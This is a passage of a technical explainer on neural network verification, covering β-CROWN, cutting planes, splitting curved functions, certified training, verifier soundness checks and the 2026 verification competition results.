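The same term also lets the verifier detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose a case requires $x\ge0$ for one neuron and $x+0.5\le0$ for another. The two terms are $-\beta x$ and $+\beta(x+0.5)$, which add up to $0.5\beta$. Increasing $\beta$ raises the lower bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks.

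They tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour per property. The methods in the first three rows of the table use the same rule for choosing which neuron to split, so they differ mainly in how they compute bounds. Each entry gives the average time and the share of properties for which verification timed out.

| Verifier | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
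|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, better splitting rule | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

On the base network, β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many cases as the linear programming method in a tenth of the time. A graphics processor can bound many cases at once, while linear programs are hard to run that way. The better splitting rule first makes a rough estimate for each neuron, then computes actual bounds for the most promising few.

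Branch and bound is useful even if it stops early, because the worst bound among the remaining cases is valid for the whole problem. PRIMA is not subject to the barrier, since it bounds groups of neurons jointly. The next table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each method certified.

| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
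| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

Only 0.5% of the images remain undecided on the small convolutional network, compared with 14.3% on the fully connected one, even though the verifier also used an exact solver to tighten some of the latter's hidden ranges. On another MNIST network, *semidefinite programming*, a tighter but much slower kind of relaxation, certified 43.4% of 200 images and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN certified 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds per image.

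### Cutting planes

Every split can double the number of cases, so it helps to tighten the bound before splitting further. One way to do this is to add a *cutting plane*, an inequality that holds for every real input but excludes some of the impossible values the relaxation allows.

Cutting planes come from *mixed integer programming*, which describes each ReLU with a variable $z$ that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a ReLU with input $y$ between $l$ and $u$, the output $h$ must satisfy $h\ge0$, $h\ge y$ and

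$$h\le u z,\qquad h\le y-l(1-z)$$

Letting $z$ take any value between 0 and 1 turns this into the triangle. In the two-neuron network, $l=-2$ and $u=2$, so $h\le 2z$ and $h\le y+2-2z$. Adding these inequalities eliminates $z$ and gives $2h\le y+2$, or $h\le y/2+1$, which is the usual upper line.

If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the inputs to the two ReLUs, their upper lines add up to $(y_1+y_2)/2+2$. But a single inequality for both neurons can be tighter:

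$$h_1+h_2\ \le\ \frac{y_1+y_2}{2}+1$$

Since $y_1+y_2=2x_1$, the right-hand side is $x_1+1$. The left-hand side is 0, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ or $2x_1$, depending on which ReLUs are active, and the inequality holds in all four cases. It lowers the upper bound from 3 to 2 without splitting.

Earlier bound propagation methods could not use inequalities that link neurons in distant layers or involve the variables $z$. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents GCP-CROWN, which handles these inequalities by giving each one its own multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for case conditions. To find useful inequalities, it runs an integer programming solver on the CPU with branching turned off, while the GPU works through the cases. The combination solved every problem in oval20, the benchmark behind the β-CROWN timings above,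 in less than five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many properties as the winner of the 2021 competition.

Finished cases can also provide cuts. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with neurons 1 and 2 active and neuron 3 inactive. It can then add

$$z_1+z_2-z_3\le1$$

which excludes exactly that combination. By itself, this achieves nothing in an ordinary search, because every other case already differs in at least one of the three neurons. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) therefore tries to shorten the list. If a neuron's multiplier is zero, its condition may not have contributed to the bound. If the proof also works without the condition on neuron 3, the cut becomes $z_1+z_2\le1$, which excludes cases the verifier has not yet examined.

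α,β-CROWN combines all of these techniques. In 2025, its developers added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the ranges in what is left. Kaulen and colleagues report that this cut the running time by more than half on problems about the stability of neural controllers.

### Splitting curved functions

A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so zero is the natural place to split it. A curved function stays curved after a split, so the verifier has to decide where to split and may have to split the same neuron again. GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues developed for α,β-CROWN, chooses the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides.

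For tanh on the range from −1 to 2, the area between CROWN's lines is 1.11. Suppose that on a range where the curve bends only one way, the tangent touches it at the middle. The area then depends on the splitting point as follows:

| Split at | Total area |
|---|---|
| No split | 1.11 |
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 (the middle) | 0.35 |
| 0.87 | 0.25 |

Before verification begins, GenBaB computes good splitting points for many possible ranges and stores them in a table. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for an LSTM or a vision Transformer, and GenBaB reuses it for every later query on that network. For an operation with two inputs, such as the products in an LSTM, GenBaB can split the range of either one. If a neuron feeds several nonlinear operations, GenBaB adds up their errors to choose the splitting point.

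The verifier also has to choose which neuron to split, and computing a full bound for every option would take too long. During its first run, GenBaB saves a linear bound on each hidden neuron in terms of the input. To score a possible split, it updates only the lines for the operations directly after that neuron, then uses the saved bound to express the result in terms of the input instead of propagating through the layers in between. An older rule for ReLUs dropped the terms that would have needed further propagation.

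Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 networks with pixel changes of up to 1/255 and a limit of 300 seconds per image. They removed images that CROWN could already certify and images on which an attack succeeded, then kept up to 100 for each network. The "basic splitting" column gives results from using the older rule and always splitting in the middle.

| Network | Tuned lines only | Basic splitting | GenBaB |
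|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

On the sine network, most of the gain came from the new rule for choosing neurons, which raised the number from 9 to 56. The better splitting points added four more. On the GELU network, the new rule added ten and the better splitting points added eight.

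The results for vision Transformers are weaker evidence that splitting curved functions helps. On a Transformer with one layer and three heads, tuned lines alone certified one image and GenBaB certified 49. But splitting only the ReLUs certified 47, so splitting the products, divisions and exponentials added two. The gain from splitting those operations was equally small on the other three Transformers. On a benchmark about electricity networks, the verifier proved 16 of 23 properties without splitting, while GenBaB proved 22 and an attack disproved the last one.

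Splitting helps least when the first bound is very loose. It certified no additional images on two MNIST networks, a nine-layer sigmoid network and a six-layer tanh network, although attacks had failed on about 30 of the uncertified images for each. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may be because these networks were not trained to be robust.

### Training the network to be certifiable

If the network's owner can retrain it, the training can make the bounds tight. *Certified training* reduces an upper bound on the worst loss that any change in the threat model could cause, whereas ordinary training reduces the loss on each image. The bound consists of differentiable operations, so the usual gradient methods can adjust the weights to lower it.

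*Interval training* uses interval bound propagation to train the network. It computes the lowest margins the intervals allow for each image, then calculates the loss as if these were the network's real output. This pushes the network towards weights for which even simple intervals stay narrow. The intervals are very loose at first, which can make training unstable, so the radius usually starts tiny and increases gradually.

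*Mixed interval and backward training* uses intervals to bound the hidden neurons and one backward pass to bound the margins, a combination auto_LiRPA calls CROWN-IBP. Its running time grows with the number of classes, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for Tiny ImageNet.

*Loss fusion*, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with auto_LiRPA, removes this factor. If $g_i$ is the margin over rival class $i$, the standard loss for classification is

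$$\log S,\qquad S=1+\sum_i e^{-g_i}$$

Loss fusion makes $S$ the output of the computational graph, so the backward pass needs one row instead of one per class. The logarithm of an upper bound on $S$ is an upper bound on the loss. The paper calls its bound on $S$ a lower bound, but the inequality it proves requires an upper bound.

Fusion can also tighten the bound. Suppose two rivals have margins $x$ and $-x$, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Bounding each margin separately gives a lower bound of −1 for both, so $S$ is at most $1+2e\approx6.44$. With fusion, the upper line for each exponential is the chord over that range. The two chords have opposite slopes, so $x$ cancels and $S$ is at most $1+e+1/e\approx4.09$, which is its true maximum.

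The table gives the training time in seconds for one pass through the data, on four graphics cards. The networks differ in design and size.

| Network | Ordinary | Interval | Mixed, without fusion | Mixed, with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer convolutional | 11.9 | 22.2 | 56.1 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 14.8 | 32.4 | 132.7 | 55.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, wide residual | 133 | 408 | out of memory | 636 |

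With fusion, mixed training took about three to five times as long as ordinary training, even with 200 classes. These are the resulting error rates:

| Data and network | ε | Training | Error without changes | Error under attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer convolutional | 8/255 | Interval | 57.95% | 67.10% | 69.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer convolutional | 8/255 | Mixed | 53.71% | 64.31% | 66.62% |
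| Tiny ImageNet, wide residual | 1/255 | Interval | 73.54% | 79.40% | 85.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet, wide residual | 1/255 | Mixed | 72.18% | 79.48% | 84.14% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, wide residual | 1/255 | Mixed | 83.77% | 89.74% | 91.27% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack error and the verified error of the mixed network differ by only 2.3 percentage points, so even a perfect verifier could certify few more images. The main problem is now the network's accuracy. It gets more than half of the unchanged images wrong, whereas the ordinary VGG16 network in Hosseini and Poovendran's experiments got 6.4% wrong. On the small ImageNet pictures, the certified network classifies 16% of the unchanged images correctly and has a certificate for fewer than 9%.

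These results date from 2020, so they illustrate the method and its drawbacks rather than the best that training can achieve today. Certified training also doesn't guarantee easy verification. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN left queries undecided on a classifier trained this way.

Someone who retrains a network has to decide how much accuracy to give up. Xu and colleagues list earlier CIFAR-10 results for the same radius, including a network with an ordinary error of 48.3% and a verified error of 72.5%. Its ordinary error is over five points lower than that of their own network, but its verified error is almost six points higher. The earlier network is better if attacks are unlikely, while theirs is better if the user needs as many certificates as possible.

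## Checking the verifier and comparing tools

A verifier's false proofs are harder to notice than its false counterexamples. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the verifier prints "proved" whether or not the proof is correct.

### How a proof can be wrong

Some causes are ordinary software errors, and others affect a single operation, such as a bounding line that crosses the function it should stay above. The user may also have stated the wrong property, even though the verifier works correctly.

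Property files in the annual verification competition describe counterexamples, and "proved" means that none exists. For robustness, a counterexample is an input on which at least one rival class outscores the correct one, so the file joins the conditions for the rivals with "or". If the user writes "and" instead, the verifier searches for an input on which every rival outscores the correct class. Such inputs are much rarer, so the verifier will often prove this property even if the network is easy to fool. A user can also verify the wrong advisory for the ACAS Xu networks by assuming that the highest score wins, as is usual. These networks issue the advisory with the lowest score.

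### Rounding

The proofs behind these verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. Suppose a neuron computes $x+16{,}777{,}216-16{,}777{,}216$, where $x$ lies between 0.6 and 1. The exact result is $x$, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic proves that the result is at least 0.6. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart, so the first addition rounds back to 16,777,216 and the result is 0. Software that combines the two large numbers first gets $x$, so the same network can give different answers on different systems.

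Researchers have exploited this weakness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found images on which a complete verifier wrongly certified an existing trained network as robust. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues gave a network a backdoor that such a verifier missed completely.

Ordinary networks have much smaller weights than the example network, so rounding usually matters only when a margin is close to zero. But the search for a certified radius ends with a margin close to zero, because bisection raises ε until the lower bound is barely positive. A user can require the margin to exceed a small buffer instead of zero, but showing that the buffer is large enough takes a separate analysis. Some tools control rounding themselves. For example, PyRAT's developers state that its bounds are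 sound in floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

### Hidden counterexamples

To test a verifier for false proofs, developers need properties that they know to be false. The counterexamples must also be hard to find, because many tools run an attack first and, if it succeeds, never reach the code that computes bounds. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to misclassify some inputs chosen in advance but to classify most other inputs correctly and robustly. Attacks then tend to fail, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any success it reports is a mistake.

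*SoundnessBench* contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision Transformers. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

A version with 60 queries was part of the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 of them and proved 14, and other tools confirmed all 14 proofs. It received a penalty on the remaining query, which no other tool answered. This was most likely for an invalid counterexample, because the rules penalise a proof only if another tool refutes it. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

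The competition also included SAT ReLU, a set of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles written as networks. Half of the puzzles have a solution. Each variable can take any value from 0 to 1. The first output reaches 1 if the network counts every clause as satisfied, and the second is 0 if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so it is a solution to the puzzle.

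SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier, reported 31 of the 50 unsolvable puzzles as proved and received 14 penalties on solvable ones. Even the 31 correct answers are suspicious, because SuperSimple uses only an attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, and a single pass of linear bounds should not be able to prove any of them. If every variable is ½, the three alternatives in each clause add up to 1.5, so the clause counts as satisfied and the first output reaches 1. The second output doesn't help either. For one variable, a suitable formula is

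$$x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$$

which equals the smaller of $x$ and $1-x$. The upper line for the ReLU is $x/2$, so the lower bound is $x-x=0$. A proof needs a bound strictly above zero, and a rounding error of 0.00000001 would be enough to produce one. Rounding would therefore explain both the 31 proofs and the 14 penalties, although some of the penalties may have been for invalid counterexamples.

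NeuralSAT answered all 100 of these queries correctly but received penalties elsewhere, so passing one such benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

### A checking routine

Before relying on a certificate, a user can run these checks:

1. Test the property on cases with known answers. The unchanged input should satisfy it. Then enlarge the threat model until an attack succeeds, and confirm that the verifier no longer reports a proof.
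2. Compare the network file given to the verifier with the deployed network on a few hundred inputs, since an error can enter when the user converts the model.
3. Sample many inputs from the threat model and compare the value of every neuron, not only the outputs, with its computed range. A value outside its range by more than rounding error reveals a bug.
4. Repeat the proof with a tool that does not share the first tool's code. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA, so they could share a mistake.
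5. Run each counterexample on the deployed software and hardware, at the deployed precision, and check that the input lies inside the threat model.
6. If the property involves a semantic perturbation layer, compare its output with that of a standard image library over the whole range of changes.

Differences in the last check may come from conventions rather than errors. Libraries measure hue in different units and fill the corners of a rotated image in different ways. They also often round brightness to whole steps, which changes a pixel's value by up to half a step, or 0.00196. To cover the stored images as well as the exact ones, the user has to add pixel noise of this size to the threat model.

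### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools but mention 11 teams, probably because Stony Brook University and Vanderbilt University each entered two tools. The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gained none if it gave no answer, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. On each benchmark, the best tool received a score of 100, and the others received scores in proportion to their points.

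Nobody knows the correct answer to most queries in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample must produce it. A tool is therefore penalized for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, to allow for rounding. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct. Suppose a network outputs its input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output stays below 1.00005. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input 1.0001 would count as a counterexample.

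Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any proof by another tool. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its ten points, but the counterexample does not count against other tools. ONNX Runtime rounds too, so the result for a borderline input can still depend on the software version.

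The organisers also introduced a new version of VNN-LIB, the file format for properties. The old version had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. It also could not express some properties. For example, checking whether a power grid prediction breaks the laws of physics requires sines and cosines, so the benchmark's creators built that calculation into the network. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar, supports nonlinear formulas, and comes with ready-made parsers for several programming languages. A property can also refer to several networks, or to several runs of one network, so users can state directly that a larger input must never give a smaller output.

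### The ranking

The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The last column of the table shows the 2025 rankings that Kaulen and colleagues report.

| Tool | Score | Queries solved | Penalties | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 2 |
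| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 4 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | – |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | – |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | – |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | 6 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | 7 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | – |

The penalties do not distinguish false proofs from invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer, for example, says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

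α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck is 65 points, and 39 of these come from a single benchmark of traffic sign networks, on which α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck 22. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, but this did not decide the result. Without those seven, it would still lead by 68 points.

A benchmark score cannot fall below zero, which limits how many points a tool can lose for wrong answers. NeuralSAT lost about 140 points in all from its 94 penalties. If it had left those queries unanswered, it would have finished third. Its listed software version is the same in both years, so its drop from second to fourth place seems to be due to new competitors, different benchmarks and possibly the stricter counterexample check.

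Scores are not comparable between years because each year's scores are relative to that year's best tool. The 2025 competition also had only 16 regular benchmarks and seven ranked tools.

The next table shows the percentage of queries each tool solved, by proof or by counterexample, on some of the larger or more complex networks.

| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
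|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 200 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 59.5 | 16.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, residual network | 200 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 55.0 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 18 | 100 | 88.9 | 83.3 | 0 |
| Power grid | 69 | 98.6 | 95.7 | 58.0 | 24.6 |
| YOLO object detector | 72 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 69.4 | 11.1 |
| Certifiably trained classifiers | 60 | 63.3 | 55.0 | 26.7 | 18.3 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 million for the residual networks. The power grid networks combine ReLUs with sigmoids, squares and trigonometric functions. The object detector is a much smaller version of YOLOv2 for images of 52 × 52 pixels. Its property requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep identifying the same object.

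### A verifier written with an AI agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using mostly Opus 4.8. It combines several established methods, including tuned ReLU slopes and integer programming, with its own branch-and-bound program for graphics processors. In its first year, it finished ahead of tools that research groups had spent much longer developing.

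Vibecheck was also the highest-ranked tool without a penalty. The organisers checked its 1,161 counterexamples directly. The evidence for its 1,947 proofs is that no tool found a valid counterexample to any of them. The hardest test was on the two benchmarks designed to detect errors, where 95 queries had counterexamples. Vibecheck found counterexamples for 89 of these queries and left the other six open, so it gave no false proofs.

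This is a good record, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of networks. At least 15 of the 24 benchmarks date from 2022 to 2024, so the developers could compare Vibecheck with known results while building it. A bug in a rarely used operation could have gone unnoticed.

Verifiers would give stronger assurance if they produced proofs that a separate, much smaller program could check step by step. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually. It would then matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

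### How much plain linear bounds can solve

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple as a baseline. Although it never splits a problem into cases, it solved 46% of the regular queries.

Most of this success came from the attack. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. It found only 544 proofs, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN, including the 31 doubtful ones from SAT ReLU. Most of the proofs in the competition therefore needed something beyond plain linear bounds, such as branch and bound.

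The benchmarks differ greatly in this respect. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 queries, one fewer than α,β-CROWN, so that benchmark no longer distinguishes good verifiers from simple ones. SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but those two benchmarks exclude every image that CROWN could certify, so this doesn't mean that linear bounds are useless on such networks.

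### Selected queries and time limits

The choice of queries also affects the other tools' percentages. For the certifiably trained classifiers, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it solved 95% of them. He then chose 60 for the competition, including 18 that had timed out and 18 that had taken more than 100 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 63% of these. The 95% figure better estimates performance on ordinary test images, but the 63% figure is more useful for comparing tools, because easy queries would hide the differences between them.

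Selection can also hide errors, so ACT's 200 proofs on the vision Transformers need an independent check. Most of these proofs took about a second each.

The time limits also affect the results. A benchmark's queries normally share six hours, so a benchmark with 1,080 queries allows only 20 seconds for each. On VGG-16, the average limit was 20 minutes. α,β-CROWN proved the first 15 properties in 9 to 26 seconds each but took about 18 minutes for each of the last three. A ten-minute limit would have reduced its result from 100% to 83%, the same as PyRAT's.

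Those 18 properties range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so a perfect score on VGG-16 does not mean that α,β-CROWN can certify ordinary ImageNet photographs against changes to every pixel. The competition measures what a tool can do in seconds or minutes on one machine, so a different tool might be better for someone who can spend a day on a single proof.

### Semantic changes in the benchmarks

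Five of the 24 regular benchmarks involve semantic changes in some form. Three use learned image generators: the sheared digits, the vehicle images from a conditional GAN, and the taxiing aircraft. safeNLP uses boxes around reworded sentences, and MetaRoom covers camera movement inside a room.

MetaRoom gives the verifier the darkest and brightest value that each pixel can take during the camera's movement, rather than the camera's position, and the verifier must certify every combination of those values. This conservative method did badly on hue shifts, but it works here because the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°. Three tools each settled 99 of the 100 queries, with 93 proofs and six counterexamples. A counterexample may be an image that no camera position would produce.

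None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a formula for hue, saturation, blur or image rotation, so the ranking is only indirect evidence of how well a tool would certify such changes. A good score suggests that the tool handles the classifier well, but the competition does not test the tool's bounds for the operations in a hue or rotation layer.
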